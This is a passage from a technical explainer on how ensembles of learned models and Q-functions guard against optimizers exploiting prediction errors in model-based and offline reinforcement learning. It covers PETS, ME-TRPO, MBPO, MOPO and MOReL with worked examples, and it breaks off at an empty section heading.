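# Ensemble uncertainty as a guard against optimizers in model-based and offline reinforcement learning

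## Learned models, ensembles and optimizers that find their errors

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by collecting rewards. Many of these programs use neural networks to predict what an action will do or how much reward it will bring in the long run, then search for the action with the best prediction. No network predicts perfectly, so the search sometimes settles on an action that looks good only because the prediction is wrong. A common guard is to train several networks to make the same prediction (an ensemble) and to distrust predictions on which they disagree. This guard can fail when networks trained on the same data make the same mistake, because their predictions then agree.

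### The parts, on a walking robot

One example task is to make a simulated two-legged robot walk forward without falling. The robot's *state* is its complete situation at one instant, including its joint angles, speeds and body height. An *action* is a set of torques for its motors. After each action the simulator returns the next state and a *reward*, a number that is higher when the robot has moved forward and stayed upright. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a tutorial on the field, gives the standard formal version, in which the aim is to maximize the expected sum of rewards. The sum usually includes a *discount* γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37.

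A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action in each state, usually a neural network. A *dynamics model* is a learned function that predicts the next state, and often the reward, from the current state and an action. Feed its prediction back in as the next input, over and over, and the result is a *rollout*, a sequence of simulated steps. (It may seem odd to learn a model of a robot that already lives in a simulator. The simulator stands in for the real world, and the learning algorithm has access only to the steps that someone recorded there.)

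A *planner* uses the dynamics model to choose actions without a trained policy. Before each step, it generates many action sequences, rolls each one out in the model and adds up the predicted rewards. The robot takes the first action of the sequence with the highest total, and the planner repeats the process from the robot's new state. The alternative is to train a policy on rollouts from the model instead of real experience.

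A *Q-function* does without the intermediate states. Q(s, a) is a learned estimate of the total discounted reward that follows when the robot takes action a in state s and then continues with its policy. In the common variant known as Q-learning, the training target for Q(s, a) is

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the recorded reward, s′ is the state that came next, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The target for one estimate therefore contains another estimate from the same function, which is why researchers call the procedure *bootstrapping*.

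### Learning without a second try

Optimizing against a learned model is a fairly good way to find the model's errors if the robot can still practise. Suppose the learned predictions overestimate how well a long lunge will work. The planner or policy picks the lunge, the robot falls, the fall joins the training data, and the next round of training lowers the estimate.

In *offline reinforcement learning*, the algorithm gets a fixed dataset and no further contact with the environment until someone deploys the finished policy. Levine and colleagues list cases where this is useful. A hospital, for instance, cannot let a half-trained policy treat patients, but it has records of what its physicians did and how the patients fared. However, no new experience corrects a wrong prediction during training. If the algorithm overrates lunging and no robot in the dataset ever lunged, the error remains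 until the deployed policy tries it.

Sticking to the recorded behaviour would avoid the problem, but the goal is to improve on that behaviour, so the algorithm has to estimate what would happen if the robot did something else. Ordinary supervised learning gives no assurance of accuracy on data unlike the training data, and a new policy changes both the actions and the states that follow from them. This mismatch is usually called distributional shift, and inputs that the training data covers thinly or not at all are *off-distribution*.

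Small errors can grow quickly under this shift. A robot that has stumbled is in a posture the data does not contain, and it may never get back to a familiar one. Levine and colleagues recount a worst-case result for the simpler task of imitating an expert. If the imitator chooses wrongly with probability ε on states like those in its data, the bound on its expected number of mistakes over an episode of H steps grows as H²ε with a fixed dataset, but only as Hε if it can collect corrected examples in the states it actually reaches. For a walk of 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in 1,000, that is the difference between a possible mistake at every step and about one mistake in total.

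### Why the search lands on the errors

Distribution shift alone could make a policy's predicted return too high or too low, but maximizing that prediction favors policies whose returns the model overestimates. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, trained policies inside a single learned neural-network model and found that performance was highly unstable on the harder simulated robots. They attributed this to policy optimization, which steers towards regions where data is scarce and the model is inaccurate. Standard remedies for overfitting were not enough. Neither was stopping training when the policy ceased to improve from held-out starting states, because the same model still evaluated the policy and tended to repeat its mistakes.

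Picking the action with the highest score can overestimate its value on average, even when each individual score is unbiased. Suppose K candidate actions all have a true value of 0, and each score is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest score then averages about 1.5 for K = 10, 2.5 for K = 100 and 3.2 for K = 1,000.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies it in randomized experiments, derives it in one line from the convexity of the maximum, so the expected maximum of several estimates is at least the maximum of their expected values. For large K the overestimate grows roughly like √(2 ln K). This growth is slow. A sharper formula in *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a probability theory paper, gives about 3.27 for a thousand candidates and 4.9 for a million.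 The same paper shows that, for large K, independent errors are the worst case among normal errors of the same size. A planner's candidate sequences often resemble one another, so their errors do too. A thousand of them therefore amount to fewer than a thousand independent tries, and the overestimate is somewhat smaller than in the example.

So far the optimizer's overestimates have done no harm, because every candidate was worth 0. But if we add a familiar action that is truly worth 1 and has a score of exactly 1, such as an ordinary step for the robot, the optimizer passes over it 82% of the time when it has ten noisy rivals worth 0, and practically always when it has a hundred.

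Q-learning has the same bias because its training target takes a maximum over estimated action values. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) simulated the situation in the example, with equally good actions and independent standard normal errors, and found that the bias of a single update grew with the number of actions. They also proved a lower bound that does not assume independence. If the errors over m equally good actions sum to zero and have mean square C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). With ten actions and C = 1, that is at least a third of a point. An inflated estimate at one state also enters the target for the state before it, so the error spreads back along the path.

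Bootstrapping spreads overestimation unevenly, which can change the ranking of the actions. A uniform overestimate would preserve the ranking and do no harm, as van Hasselt and colleagues note. In the Atari games where their standard deep Q-learning agent overestimated most, its score dropped when the overestimation began. To reduce the bias, they chose the action with one network and evaluated it with another. This removed the bias entirely in the simulation with independent errors. In the practical algorithm, the second network is an older copy of the first, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) reports that this version only partly corrects the bias. The correction depends on how independent the two networks' errors are, and ensembles likewise depend on the independence of their members' errors.

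### What an ensemble adds

An ensemble here is a set of networks trained on the same prediction task. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes the usual recipe, in which each *member* has the same architecture and training data but a different random seed, which determines its initial weights and the order of the training examples. The dynamics models of Kurutach and colleagues differed only in these two ways. Some recipes also give each member its own random sample of the data.

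The near-copies in an ensemble mostly agree on the training data, because training penalizes each of them for missing the same recorded outcomes. Away from the data, no recorded outcomes constrain them, so each member extrapolates in a way that depends on its initial weights and training history. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) illustrates this in one dimension with five networks trained to label points on a line as 0 or 1. Between −2 and 2 their predictions diverged, with some networks confident and others undecided. Around −4 and 4, where the data contained both labels for similar points, every network was correctly undecided.

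Those two regions correspond to two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, such as a floor that is slippery in patches the robot cannot detect. More data would improve our estimate of it but would not remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of data, and it is the kind that matters for the lunge. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes how an ensemble separates the two. Each member predicts a mean and a variance for the same input. The average of the members' variances is the aleatoric part, and the variance of their means is the epistemic part. If three members predict forward speeds of 1, 2 and 3, each with a variance of 0.5, the aleatoric part is 0.5 and the epistemic part is 2/3.

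The second quantity, or its square root, is the *disagreement*. A typical guard subtracts a multiple of it from the predicted reward:

penalized score = average prediction − λ × disagreement,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Not every method follows this formula. The offline method MOPO also subtracts a penalty from the reward, but bases it on the largest standard deviation that any single member predicts. Other designs do without an explicit penalty: the planner PETS averages predicted returns over rollouts from different members, and SAC-N trains many Q-functions and takes the lowest estimate. Where a method deliberately scores an action below its average estimate because the estimate is uncertain, researchers speak of *pessimism*.

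A toy problem in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) shows both the benefit and the drawback of penalizing ensemble uncertainty. An agent faces two slot machines, but the dataset holds plays of only one, which pays out half the time. The ensemble's payout predictions were about ten times as spread out for the unfamiliar machine as for the familiar one. With a large enough λ, the agent always plays the familiar machine. That is the right choice if the other machine is worse, but if it is better, the agent never finds out. An unpenalized agent that remembers its own results tries the second machine, sees that it pays and stays with it. Ni and colleagues conclude that heavy pessimism hurts most when the dataset contains little good behaviour. Raising λ until the policy is safe can therefore keep the agent from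 better actions, which matters for both of the failures below.

### Two ways the guard can fail

Sometimes the members disagree, but the penalty is too small. As before, the ordinary step is worth 1, and all members agree on its value. If the lunge is worth 0 but the members' predictions for it average 3 with a spread of 1, then at λ = 1 the lunge scores 2 and wins. Any λ above 2 puts the ordinary step ahead. Raising λ fixes this failure, but it has the drawback shown in the slot machine example. Choosing λ is also hard in practice, because the obvious way is to try out several policies on the robot, which offline learning rules out.

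The other failure, in which the members agree and are wrong, is worse. If the average prediction for the lunge is still 3 but the spread is only 0.1, λ has to exceed 20 before the robot declines to lunge, and a penalty that large would rule out almost everything else the robot might usefully do. With a spread of zero, no λ is large enough. An error that all members make alike is a *shared error*, and their disagreement does not reveal it.

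Averaging an ensemble reduces overestimation much less when its members share part of their error. In the example of the thousand worthless actions, suppose five members score every action, each with an error of standard deviation 1, and the optimizer picks the action with the highest average score. If the members' errors are fully independent, the winner's overestimate falls from 3.2 to about 1.45. If half of each error's variance is common to all members, the overestimate is 2.5. Going from five members to a hundred only lowers that to 2.3, because averaging does not reduce the shared half. Penalizing disagreement among the members would not single out the winning action either, because every action in this example is equally uncertain and disagreement is no larger, on average, at the winner than elsewhere. The penalty can help only to the extent that members disagree more where their errors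 are larger, and whether they do has to be measured.

Ensemble members can be expected to share errors because they have the same architecture, data and training objective, and most of the reasons one network extrapolates badly apply to the others too. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, warns, without measuring the effect, that highly correlated members yield narrow uncertainty estimates even when their common prediction is inaccurate. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) measures the effect in networks that operate on graphs. Members with independent starting weights made very similar predictions, and they continued to agree when the researchers shifted the inputs and the errors grew. Under that shift, the ensemble improved on a single network by less than 3% on a standard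 measure of how well the predicted probabilities fit.

Graph networks may be an unusually bad case, since the paper's explanation is that these networks converge to similar functions. But *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), an earlier study of deep ensembles in general, found that after accounting for a single model's uncertainty, the variance among members was not reliably higher on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. It advised caution in interpreting that variance as epistemic uncertainty. The 2026 review of uncertainty methods reports that deep ensembles outperformed approximate Bayesian alternatives in several independent benchmarks, including at recognizing unfamiliar inputs, though their lead was smaller once the single networks were well calibrated. Even if deep ensembles are the best detectors available, they could still miss many unfamiliar inputs.

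These studies test ensembles on inputs that researchers chose, rather than inputs that an optimizer found. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026), from a neighbouring field, does include an optimizer. It simulated the assignment of refugees to cities so that no assignment rule could raise employment above what random assignment achieves. It then followed a published procedure, which fits a model of employment, searches for the assignment with the highest predicted employment, and reports the predicted gain. The reported gain was around 60%. A variant that refits the model on resampled data, which resembles an ensemble, still reported substantial and stable gains.

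Their explanation amounts to a shared error. Practitioners regularize their models to prevent overfitting, and regularization pulls estimates towards zero where data is thin. The resulting bias is small on the historical data but can be large on the cases a new policy favours, and it has the same direction in every model fitted the same way. Bastani and colleagues construct an example in which the false gain can be arbitrarily large even when one model is used for choosing and another, fitted to separate data, for evaluating. The refugee problem involves one decision per person and no penalty on disagreement, so it is weak evidence of how often ensembles in reinforcement learning fail this way. It does show that stable predictions across refitted models do not guarantee protection against an optimizer.

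### D4RL and the kinds of evidence

Much of the offline evidence comes from *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of tasks and datasets. Each task pairs a fixed dataset, typically a million recorded steps, with a simulator in which researchers test the finished policy. Work on ensembles most often uses three simulated walkers: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, and HalfCheetah. The datasets differ in which policies generated them. "Random" data comes from an untrained policy and "medium" data from a partly trained one. "Medium-replay" data is all the experience collected while training that policy, and "medium-expert" data mixes expert runs with weaker ones.

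Scores run on a common scale:

score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return).

A policy that acts at random scores 0 and the reference expert scores 100. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this scale. For HalfCheetah, it gives reference returns of −280.18 for the random policy and 12135.0 for the expert, so a score of 50 means a return of about 5,927. A policy that outperforms the expert scores above 100.

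Two features of the benchmark affect what we can learn about ensembles from its scores. Fu and colleagues note that their tasks do not explore randomness in the environment in depth, so an ensemble has much less need to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. They also observe that earlier studies tuned their settings by running policies in the simulator, which a real offline user could not do, and they set aside some tasks for tuning and others for the final test. A method whose λ was tuned in the simulator has had help with the first of the two failures.

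A high score reflects the whole algorithm, and the ensemble is only one part of it. Other kinds of evidence can separate the parts better. Proofs state the conditions under which a penalty is large enough. Toy problems and planning experiments show what an optimizer does with a known error. Direct measurements compare the ensemble's disagreement with the true prediction error on the states a policy visits. Ablations remove the penalty or the model's errors to see whether the score changes. Trials on robots and other hardware test the method outside simulation. Experiments on reward models, which score the answers of language models, test the same guard in a setting without physics.

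## How planners and policies use an ensemble of dynamics models

Five algorithms published between 2018 and 2020 established the main ways of using an ensemble of dynamics models. PETS is a planner, and the other four (ME-TRPO, MBPO, MOPO and MOReL) train a policy on simulated steps. PETS, ME-TRPO and MBPO suit an agent that can keep collecting real data, and none of them reduces the reward when the models disagree. MOPO and MOReL learn from a fixed dataset, and both penalize uncertain steps.

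### PETS: a planner that averages over members

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling). The robot acts at random in the first trial. Before each later trial, the algorithm trains an ensemble of dynamics models on all the steps recorded so far.

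The ensemble has five members, each trained on its own *bootstrap* sample, which is N steps drawn at random with replacement from the N recorded steps. This statistical bootstrap is unrelated to the bootstrapping of Q-functions. Each sample contains about 63% of the distinct steps, some of them more than once. Training on different samples adds to the disagreement that different initial weights already cause between members where data is thin.

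Each member predicts a probability distribution. For every number in the state, such as a joint angle, it outputs the mean μ and the variance σ² of the change over one step. Training minimizes

(μ − y)² / σ² + log σ²,

where y is the change that actually occurred. A large variance makes errors cheap, but the logarithm makes a large variance expensive. The sum is smallest when σ² equals the average squared error, so in regions with plenty of data the variance settles at the size of the real noise. In regions without data, nothing in the training fixes it. Chua and colleagues noticed that the predicted variance there sometimes collapsed to zero or exploded towards infinity. They therefore confined it to the range of values it took on the training data.

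During a trial, PETS chooses each action as follows:

1. Draw a batch of candidate action sequences from a probability distribution over sequences.
2. For each candidate, make 20 copies of the robot's current state, which the paper calls *particles*, and simulate each copy to the end of the planning horizon.
3. Score the candidate by averaging the reward over the 20 particles at each step and adding up the averages.
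4. Shift the distribution towards the candidates with the best scores, and go back to step 1 for another round.
5. After the last round, carry out only the first action of the best sequence. Then observe the robot's real new state and plan again from there.

The search in steps 1 to 4 is the *cross-entropy method*. Chua and colleagues compared it with plain random sampling on HalfCheetah, giving each method 2,500 candidates. The cross-entropy method, which used five rounds of 500, did much better. The comparison used the true simulator, which has no errors to exploit. In a learned model, a stronger search also finds the model's mistakes more efficiently. Replanning at every step limits the damage somewhat, because each new plan starts from the robot's actual state.

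Step 2 doesn't specify which member simulates which particle, and Chua and colleagues tried two methods. Under *TS1*, each particle gets a randomly chosen member at every step. Under *TS∞*, a particle keeps the same member for the whole rollout. TS∞ fits the idea that the robot obeys fixed physical laws, although nobody knows which member describes them best. It also lets the planner separate the two kinds of uncertainty, because the spread among particles that share a member is aleatoric and the spread between these groups is epistemic.

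PETS computes no penalty from either quantity. The score is

score = Σₜ (1/20) Σₚ r(sₜᵖ, aₜ),

where sₜᵖ is the state of particle p at step t and aₜ is the planned action. If the reward is forward speed, then a plan for which three members predict speeds of 1, 2 and 3 scores exactly as well as a plan for which all three predict 2.

Disagreement can still lower a score indirectly. Suppose the robot earns a bonus for staying upright, and a certain lunge tips half the particles to the left and half to the right. None of the particles earns the bonus, although the average of their states is an upright robot. PETS averages the rewards, not the states, so the lunge scores badly. The spread of particles also makes the planner in effect ignore the distant future, because after many steps the particles are so scattered that later actions hardly change the average reward. Chua and colleagues credit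 this for PETS's tolerance of planning horizons that are too long.

### ME-TRPO: a policy that has to please most of the members

In ME-TRPO (Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization), Kurutach and colleagues also let a randomly chosen member predict each simulated step, but they used the steps to train a policy. In each iteration, the robot takes 3,000 real steps, or 6,000 for a simulated humanoid, and all members train on the data collected so far. The policy then improves on simulated steps only, using trust region policy optimization, which limits how much a single update can change the policy's behaviour.

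Each update uses 50,000 simulated steps, about 17 times as many as the robot has just collected, and there are many updates before the robot collects more data. With this much simulated training, the policy can easily learn to exploit the model's errors. Kurutach and colleagues observed this on a swimming task when they replaced the ensemble with a single model. By the end of a round of policy training, the predicted return had risen while the real return had fallen.

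ME-TRPO uses the ensemble to decide when to stop a round of policy updates. After every five updates, it estimates the policy's return in each member separately and counts the members in which the return has improved. Training continues while more than 70% of the members show an improvement, which for five members means at least four. If the count falls short, the algorithm allows a limited number of further updates in case the policy recovers, then collects more data with the robot. This check can catch a policy that exploits an error in one member, because the estimated return improves only in that member, but it misses an error that all the members share, because the estimated return then improves in every one.

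Kurutach and colleagues also compared ways of drawing simulated steps from the members. Using the mean or median of the members' predictions did not prevent overfitting, and on HalfCheetah performance dropped late in training. The policy could also still overfit when one member was kept for a whole episode, which corresponds to TS∞. Switching members at every step was the most robust choice across the tasks. A plausible reason is that a policy exploiting model errors then has to succeed under all the members, not just one that stays fixed for the whole episode. Performance also improved as the ensemble grew from one member to 5, 10 and 20.

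They also tried replacing the vote with a check of the policy's true return, which a real user could not do without running the policy. Surprisingly, this was not the best stopping rule. It was too cautious, so the robot explored too little and the dynamics model ended up worse. Some exploitation of the model is therefore useful while the robot can still practise.

### MBPO: short rollouts from real states

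Kurutach and colleagues simulated whole episodes from the start, on tasks of only 100 or 200 steps. The standard versions of these tasks last 1,000 steps, and over that length small prediction errors accumulate until the simulated robot bears little relation to the real one. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) made rollout length independent of task length. Its algorithm, MBPO (Model-Based Policy Optimization), stores all the real states the robot has visited and runs many short rollouts instead of a few long ones. Each rollout starts from a randomly chosen stored state and simulates only k steps with the current policy.

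MBPO's ensemble has seven members, which train on bootstrap samples and predict a mean and a variance, as in PETS. A randomly chosen member predicts each step of a rollout. For every real step, MBPO generates 400 rollouts and updates the policy 20 to 40 times. On Hopper, the rollout length k stays at 1 until the 20th round of 1,000 real steps, then increases linearly to 15 at the 100th.

MBPO can train a policy for a 1,000-step task with one-step rollouts because it also learns a Q-function, which estimates the reward after the rollout ends. Errors in the dynamics model can therefore compound over at most k steps, the length of the rollout. But short rollouts don't correct errors in the Q-function, which still spread through bootstrapping.

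How long a rollout should be depends on how fast the policy moves away from the data. Let ε_π measure how much the current policy's choices differ from those of the policy that collected the data, and let ε_m measure the model's error on the states the current policy visits. Janner and colleagues prove a lower bound on the policy's real return. It equals the return from the branched rollouts minus a gap that, after some algebra, is proportional to

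γᵏ ε_π / (1 − γ) + k ε_m.

Extending the rollout from k to k + 1 steps shrinks the first term by γᵏ ε_π and raises the second by ε_m, so it helps only if ε_m is smaller than γᵏ ε_π. For the first simulated step (k = 0), this means the model's error must be smaller than the change in the policy. At γ = 0.99, if the model's error is nine tenths of the policy change, the best rollout length is 11 steps.

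Janner and colleagues started from a more cautious estimate, which takes the model's error under the new policy to be its error on the old data plus 2ε_π. That sum always exceeds ε_π, so under this bound it is never worth using the model. They then measured how the model's error grows as a policy drifts from its data, and found that it grows more slowly when the model has more training data. They use this result to justify rollouts of more than zero steps.

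They concluded that combining an ensemble with short rollouts is enough to prevent exploitation. They showed that, on Hopper, a policy's returns in the model and in the real environment were highly correlated, and that on the other tasks the model tended to underestimate returns. This is good evidence for the setting they tested, in which the robot kept adding real data throughout training, but much weaker evidence for a fixed dataset.

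MBPO remains a standard starting point. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style account, describes the usual practice as mixing roughly 5 to 20 simulated steps with each real step, using the real steps to counter the model's bias. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024), which builds on MBPO, points out that the stored real states both train the model, and so determine where it is accurate, and serve as starting points for rollouts. Longer rollouts can move the simulated data further from the real data. The 2024 method therefore estimates where the model is reliable and adapts the length of rollouts accordingly, instead of using one fixed length.

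### MOPO: subtracting a penalty from the reward

MOPO (Model-based Offline Policy Optimization) adapts MBPO to a fixed dataset. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) observed that MBPO, run on recorded data alone, already did much better than the same policy learner without a model. But MBPO had no mechanism to keep the policy out of regions where the model was wrong.

MOPO trains seven members and keeps the five that best predict 1,000 recorded steps held back from training. From there it follows MBPO, except that the robot never moves. It picks a recorded state, lets the policy choose an action, has a random member predict the next state and reward, and repeats this for one or five steps on most tasks. Before a simulated step enters the store, MOPO replaces its reward r with

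r − λ · u(s, a),

where u(s, a) estimates the model's error for that state and action. The policy then trains on batches of 256 steps, of which 5% are real and the rest simulated. Yu and colleagues prove that the penalized return is a lower bound on the real return, provided that u is never smaller than the model's true error.

Nobody can compute such a u in practice, so MOPO uses a substitute. Each of its five members predicts a variance for every number in the next state. MOPO combines each member's variances into a single number, using a matrix norm, and takes the largest of the five results. (The paper's formula applies the norm to the variances, but its text calls the result a standard deviation.) The three members from before predict speeds of 1, 2 and 3, each with a variance of 0.5. MOPO's penalty depends only on the 0.5, so it would be the same if the predicted speeds were 0, 10 and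 20.

MOPO's penalty is nominally a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, although the danger offline comes from lack of data. Yu and colleagues wanted an estimate that covers both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They took the maximum over members to be more conservative, and they acknowledge that the estimator has no theoretical guarantee. It may still respond to lack of data. A predicted variance reflects real noise only where recorded steps constrain it. Elsewhere it is an extrapolation, and the largest of five extrapolations has some chance of being big. But off-distribution variances sometimes collapsed to zero in the PETS experiments, and the same collapse here would remove the penalty where it is needed. In an ablation on two D4RL datasets, the variance penalty did about as well as one based on disagreement.

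Yu and colleagues tuned λ in the simulator. For each D4RL dataset, they tried λ = 1 and λ = 5 with rollouts of one and five steps and reported the combination with the best final score. For two datasets, they used other values of λ that worked better.

The argument for a penalty rather than a ban is that useful behaviour may lie outside the data. Yu and colleagues took recordings of HalfCheetah learning to run and changed the rewards to encourage jumping as well. The best recorded episode scored 1,809 under the new rewards, and MOPO's policy scored 4,017. On this task and a similar one, they generated the simulated steps with random actions instead of the policy's own, which worked better, possibly because random actions explored the unfamiliar states more thoroughly.

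### MOReL: ending the rollout where members disagree

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, developed their offline method at the same time as MOPO, and they did use disagreement. Their ensemble has four members, which differ only in their random seeds. For each simulated state and action, MOReL (Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning) finds the two members whose predictions lie furthest apart:

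disc(s, a) = max over i, j of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖,

where fᵢ(s, a) is the next state that member i predicts. If this gap is no larger than a threshold, the step counts as known and the rollout goes on with the ordinary reward. If it is larger, the simulated robot moves to an artificial state called HALT, which it can never leave and which pays −κ at every step from then on. At γ = 0.99, those payments add up to −100κ. In the proofs, κ is the size of the largest reward the task allows, so HALT is as bad as the worst possible real outcome. A policy trained in this altered model learns to stay away from unknown steps.

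The threshold must be tuned, and the right value depends on the size of the ensemble, because the largest gap between two members' predictions is usually wider in a larger ensemble. If the members' predictions of a single number were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the largest gap would average about 2.1 among four members and 3.1 among ten.

Under MOPO, as Yu and colleagues point out, a policy can take a few risky actions, incur a penalty for each, and return to familiar states. MOReL would end the rollout at the first of those actions. A large enough predicted reward can also outweigh MOPO's penalty. If the model wrongly predicts a reward of 1,000 for some step and λ · u is 3, the penalized reward is still 997, and an optimizer will take the step. MOReL's threshold ignores the predicted reward, so the rollout ends there however large that reward is.

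Kidambi and colleagues checked whether the altered model still overestimated its policies' returns. In four walking tasks with data from a partly trained policy, the return in the altered model stayed close to the real return throughout training and never substantially exceeded it. A working guard should produce this result, but the test used data from only one kind of policy and a tuned threshold.

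In their theory, a step counts as known only if one can guarantee that the model's prediction is close to the truth. This algorithm replaces that guarantee with agreement among four ensemble members.

Researchers still use this design. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls MOReL the canonical method among those that constrain the learned model. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ends rollouts when they reach unreliable regions, but with a reward of zero rather than a large negative one. A zero reward deters a policy only if continuing would have earned a positive return. If every step has a small negative reward, as when a robot is penalized for the energy it uses, stopping early at zero would be better than continuing, so the method depends on assumptions about the range of possible values.

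### Three actions under each rule

A small example shows how these rules differ. Suppose the robot can choose among three actions, and each of five ensemble members simulates what follows each action and adds up the rewards. Action C is an ordinary step that the data covers well, and its true value is 5. Actions A and B are unfamiliar. B's true value is 1, and A's is unknown.

| Action | Members' estimates | Average | Average minus one standard deviation | Lowest estimate | Largest gap |
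|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 2, 9, 1, 8 | 6 | 2.3 | 1 | 9 |
| B | 9, 9.1, 8.9, 9, 9 | 9 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 0.2 |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Between A and C, a planner that averages, as PETS does, prefers A by 6 to 5. Subtracting the disagreement reverses the choice when λ exceeds 0.27. Taking the lowest estimate, as some offline methods do with Q-functions, also puts C ahead, and so does MOReL's rule for any threshold below 9. The vote in ME-TRPO would also go against A, because only three of the five members (60%) rate A above C and the rule requires 70%.

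Choosing A can be reasonable, because if the five estimates are equally plausible, A is worth more than C on average. A robot that can practise also learns something by trying A. But for a policy that has to be right the first time, the two members that predict 1 and 2 are a good reason to stay with C.

With B available again, every rule that uses these estimates picks it. B has the highest average and the highest minimum, and every member's estimate is higher for B than for C. The penalty would put C ahead of B only if λ exceeded 63. MOReL would need a threshold below 0.2 to do the same, which would also end the rollout at almost any step where the members differ slightly.

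Whether MOPO rejects B depends on the variances that the members predict, which are not in the table. If we treat each action as a single step and the variances for C are near zero, then at λ = 1 MOPO rejects B only if u for B is greater than 4. It could be that large, since nothing constrains the variance for an unfamiliar action, but the members' agreement on the value of B gives no reason to expect it.

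With PETS, ME-TRPO or MBPO, the robot tries B and gets a reward of 1 instead of the predicted 9, and retraining in the next round lowers all five members' estimates. With an offline method, the robot doesn't try B during training, so the final policy still prefers B when it is deployed.

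## Theory: what the guarantees assume and what agreement cannot show

In the last example, all five members overrated action B in a similar way, and every rule that used their estimates chose it. Yu and colleagues prove that the penalized return in MOPO never exceeds the real return, but their proof assumes that the penalty is large wherever the model is wrong. That assumption may not hold at B.

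### Deriving MOPO's lower bound

The proof compares a policy's return in the learned model with its return in the real environment. Suppose for simplicity that the algorithm knows the reward function, so the two returns differ only because the model predicts the wrong next states. Let W(j) be the expected return when the model simulates the first j steps and the real environment takes over from there. W(0) is then the real return, and W(j) approaches the return in the model as j grows. The gap between the two returns is the sum of the changes from W(0) to W(1), W(1) to W(2), and so on, because the terms in between cancel. Yu and colleagues call this result the *telescoping lemma*.

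Each change is easy to work out. W(j) and W(j + 1) share the same simulated steps up to the state s and action a at step j. In W(j + 1) the next state comes from the model, in W(j) it comes from the real environment, and both continue in the real environment after that. The change is therefore γ^(j+1) times the average of

G(s, a) = average V(s′) with s′ from the model − average V(s′) with s′ from reality,

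where V(s′) is the real return that the policy would earn from s′ onwards. Adding up the changes gives

model return − real return = average of γ·G(s₀, a₀) + γ²·G(s₁, a₁) + γ³·G(s₂, a₂) + …,

and the average runs over rollouts in the model. So a prediction error matters only if it changes how much reward the policy can still earn. Misplacing the robot's foot by a millimetre may cost nothing, but missing a fall can cost the rest of the episode.

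Nobody can compute G offline, because V depends on the real environment. Yu and colleagues replace it with an upper bound. If every reward lies between 0 and r_max, V lies between 0 and r_max/(1 − γ). Let D(s, a) be the *total variation distance* between the model's distribution over next states and the real one. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Moving a share D of the probability from one set of next states to another can change the average of V by at most D times its range:

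|G(s, a)| ≤ r_max/(1 − γ) · D(s, a).

(If rewards can be as low as −r_max, the range doubles and so does the constant.)

Now suppose we have a function u with u(s, a) ≥ D(s, a) for every state and action. Yu and colleagues call this an *admissible error estimator*. Setting λ = γ · r_max/(1 − γ) and putting the largest possible error in place of every G gives

real return ≥ average of the discounted sum of r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a),

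and the right-hand side is the return in the model with MOPO's penalized reward. Because this holds for every policy, it also holds for the one that the optimizer finds. However hard the optimizer searches, it cannot push the penalized return above the real one.

A lower bound alone would not make the policy good, since a policy with a hugely negative penalized return satisfies it too. Yu and colleagues therefore also prove that the policy π̂ with the highest penalized return satisfies

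real return of π̂ ≥ real return of π − 2λ · U(π)

for every other policy π, where U(π) is the expected discounted sum of u along π's rollouts in the model. The factor of 2 arises because the model may underrate π by up to λ · U(π), and the penalty then subtracts the same amount again. If π is the policy that collected the data, the model should be accurate where π goes, U(π) should be small, and MOPO should do about as well as the recorded behaviour or better.

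With a discount of 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1, λ = 0.99 · 1/0.01 = 99, and the highest possible return is 100. If u is 0.001 at every step of the recorded behaviour, then U = 0.001/0.01 = 0.1, and under the theorem MOPO's policy could fall up to 2λU = 19.8 points short of the recorded one. At u = 0.005 the possible shortfall is 99 points, which makes the guarantee almost useless.

Total variation also penalizes near misses heavily. Physics simulators like those behind D4RL's walkers are deterministic, so the real next state is a single point, and a model that predicts a normal distribution has a total variation distance of 1 from it, however close the mean is. Taken literally, an admissible u would then be 1 at every step. Yu and colleagues offer an alternative bound for this case, in which G is at most L times the distance between the predicted and the real next state, where L limits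 how fast V can change with the state. This gives near misses a small penalty, but they concede that the assumption about L generally cannot be verified. For a robot on the edge of falling, a small change of posture can change V a lot.

### The λ that people use

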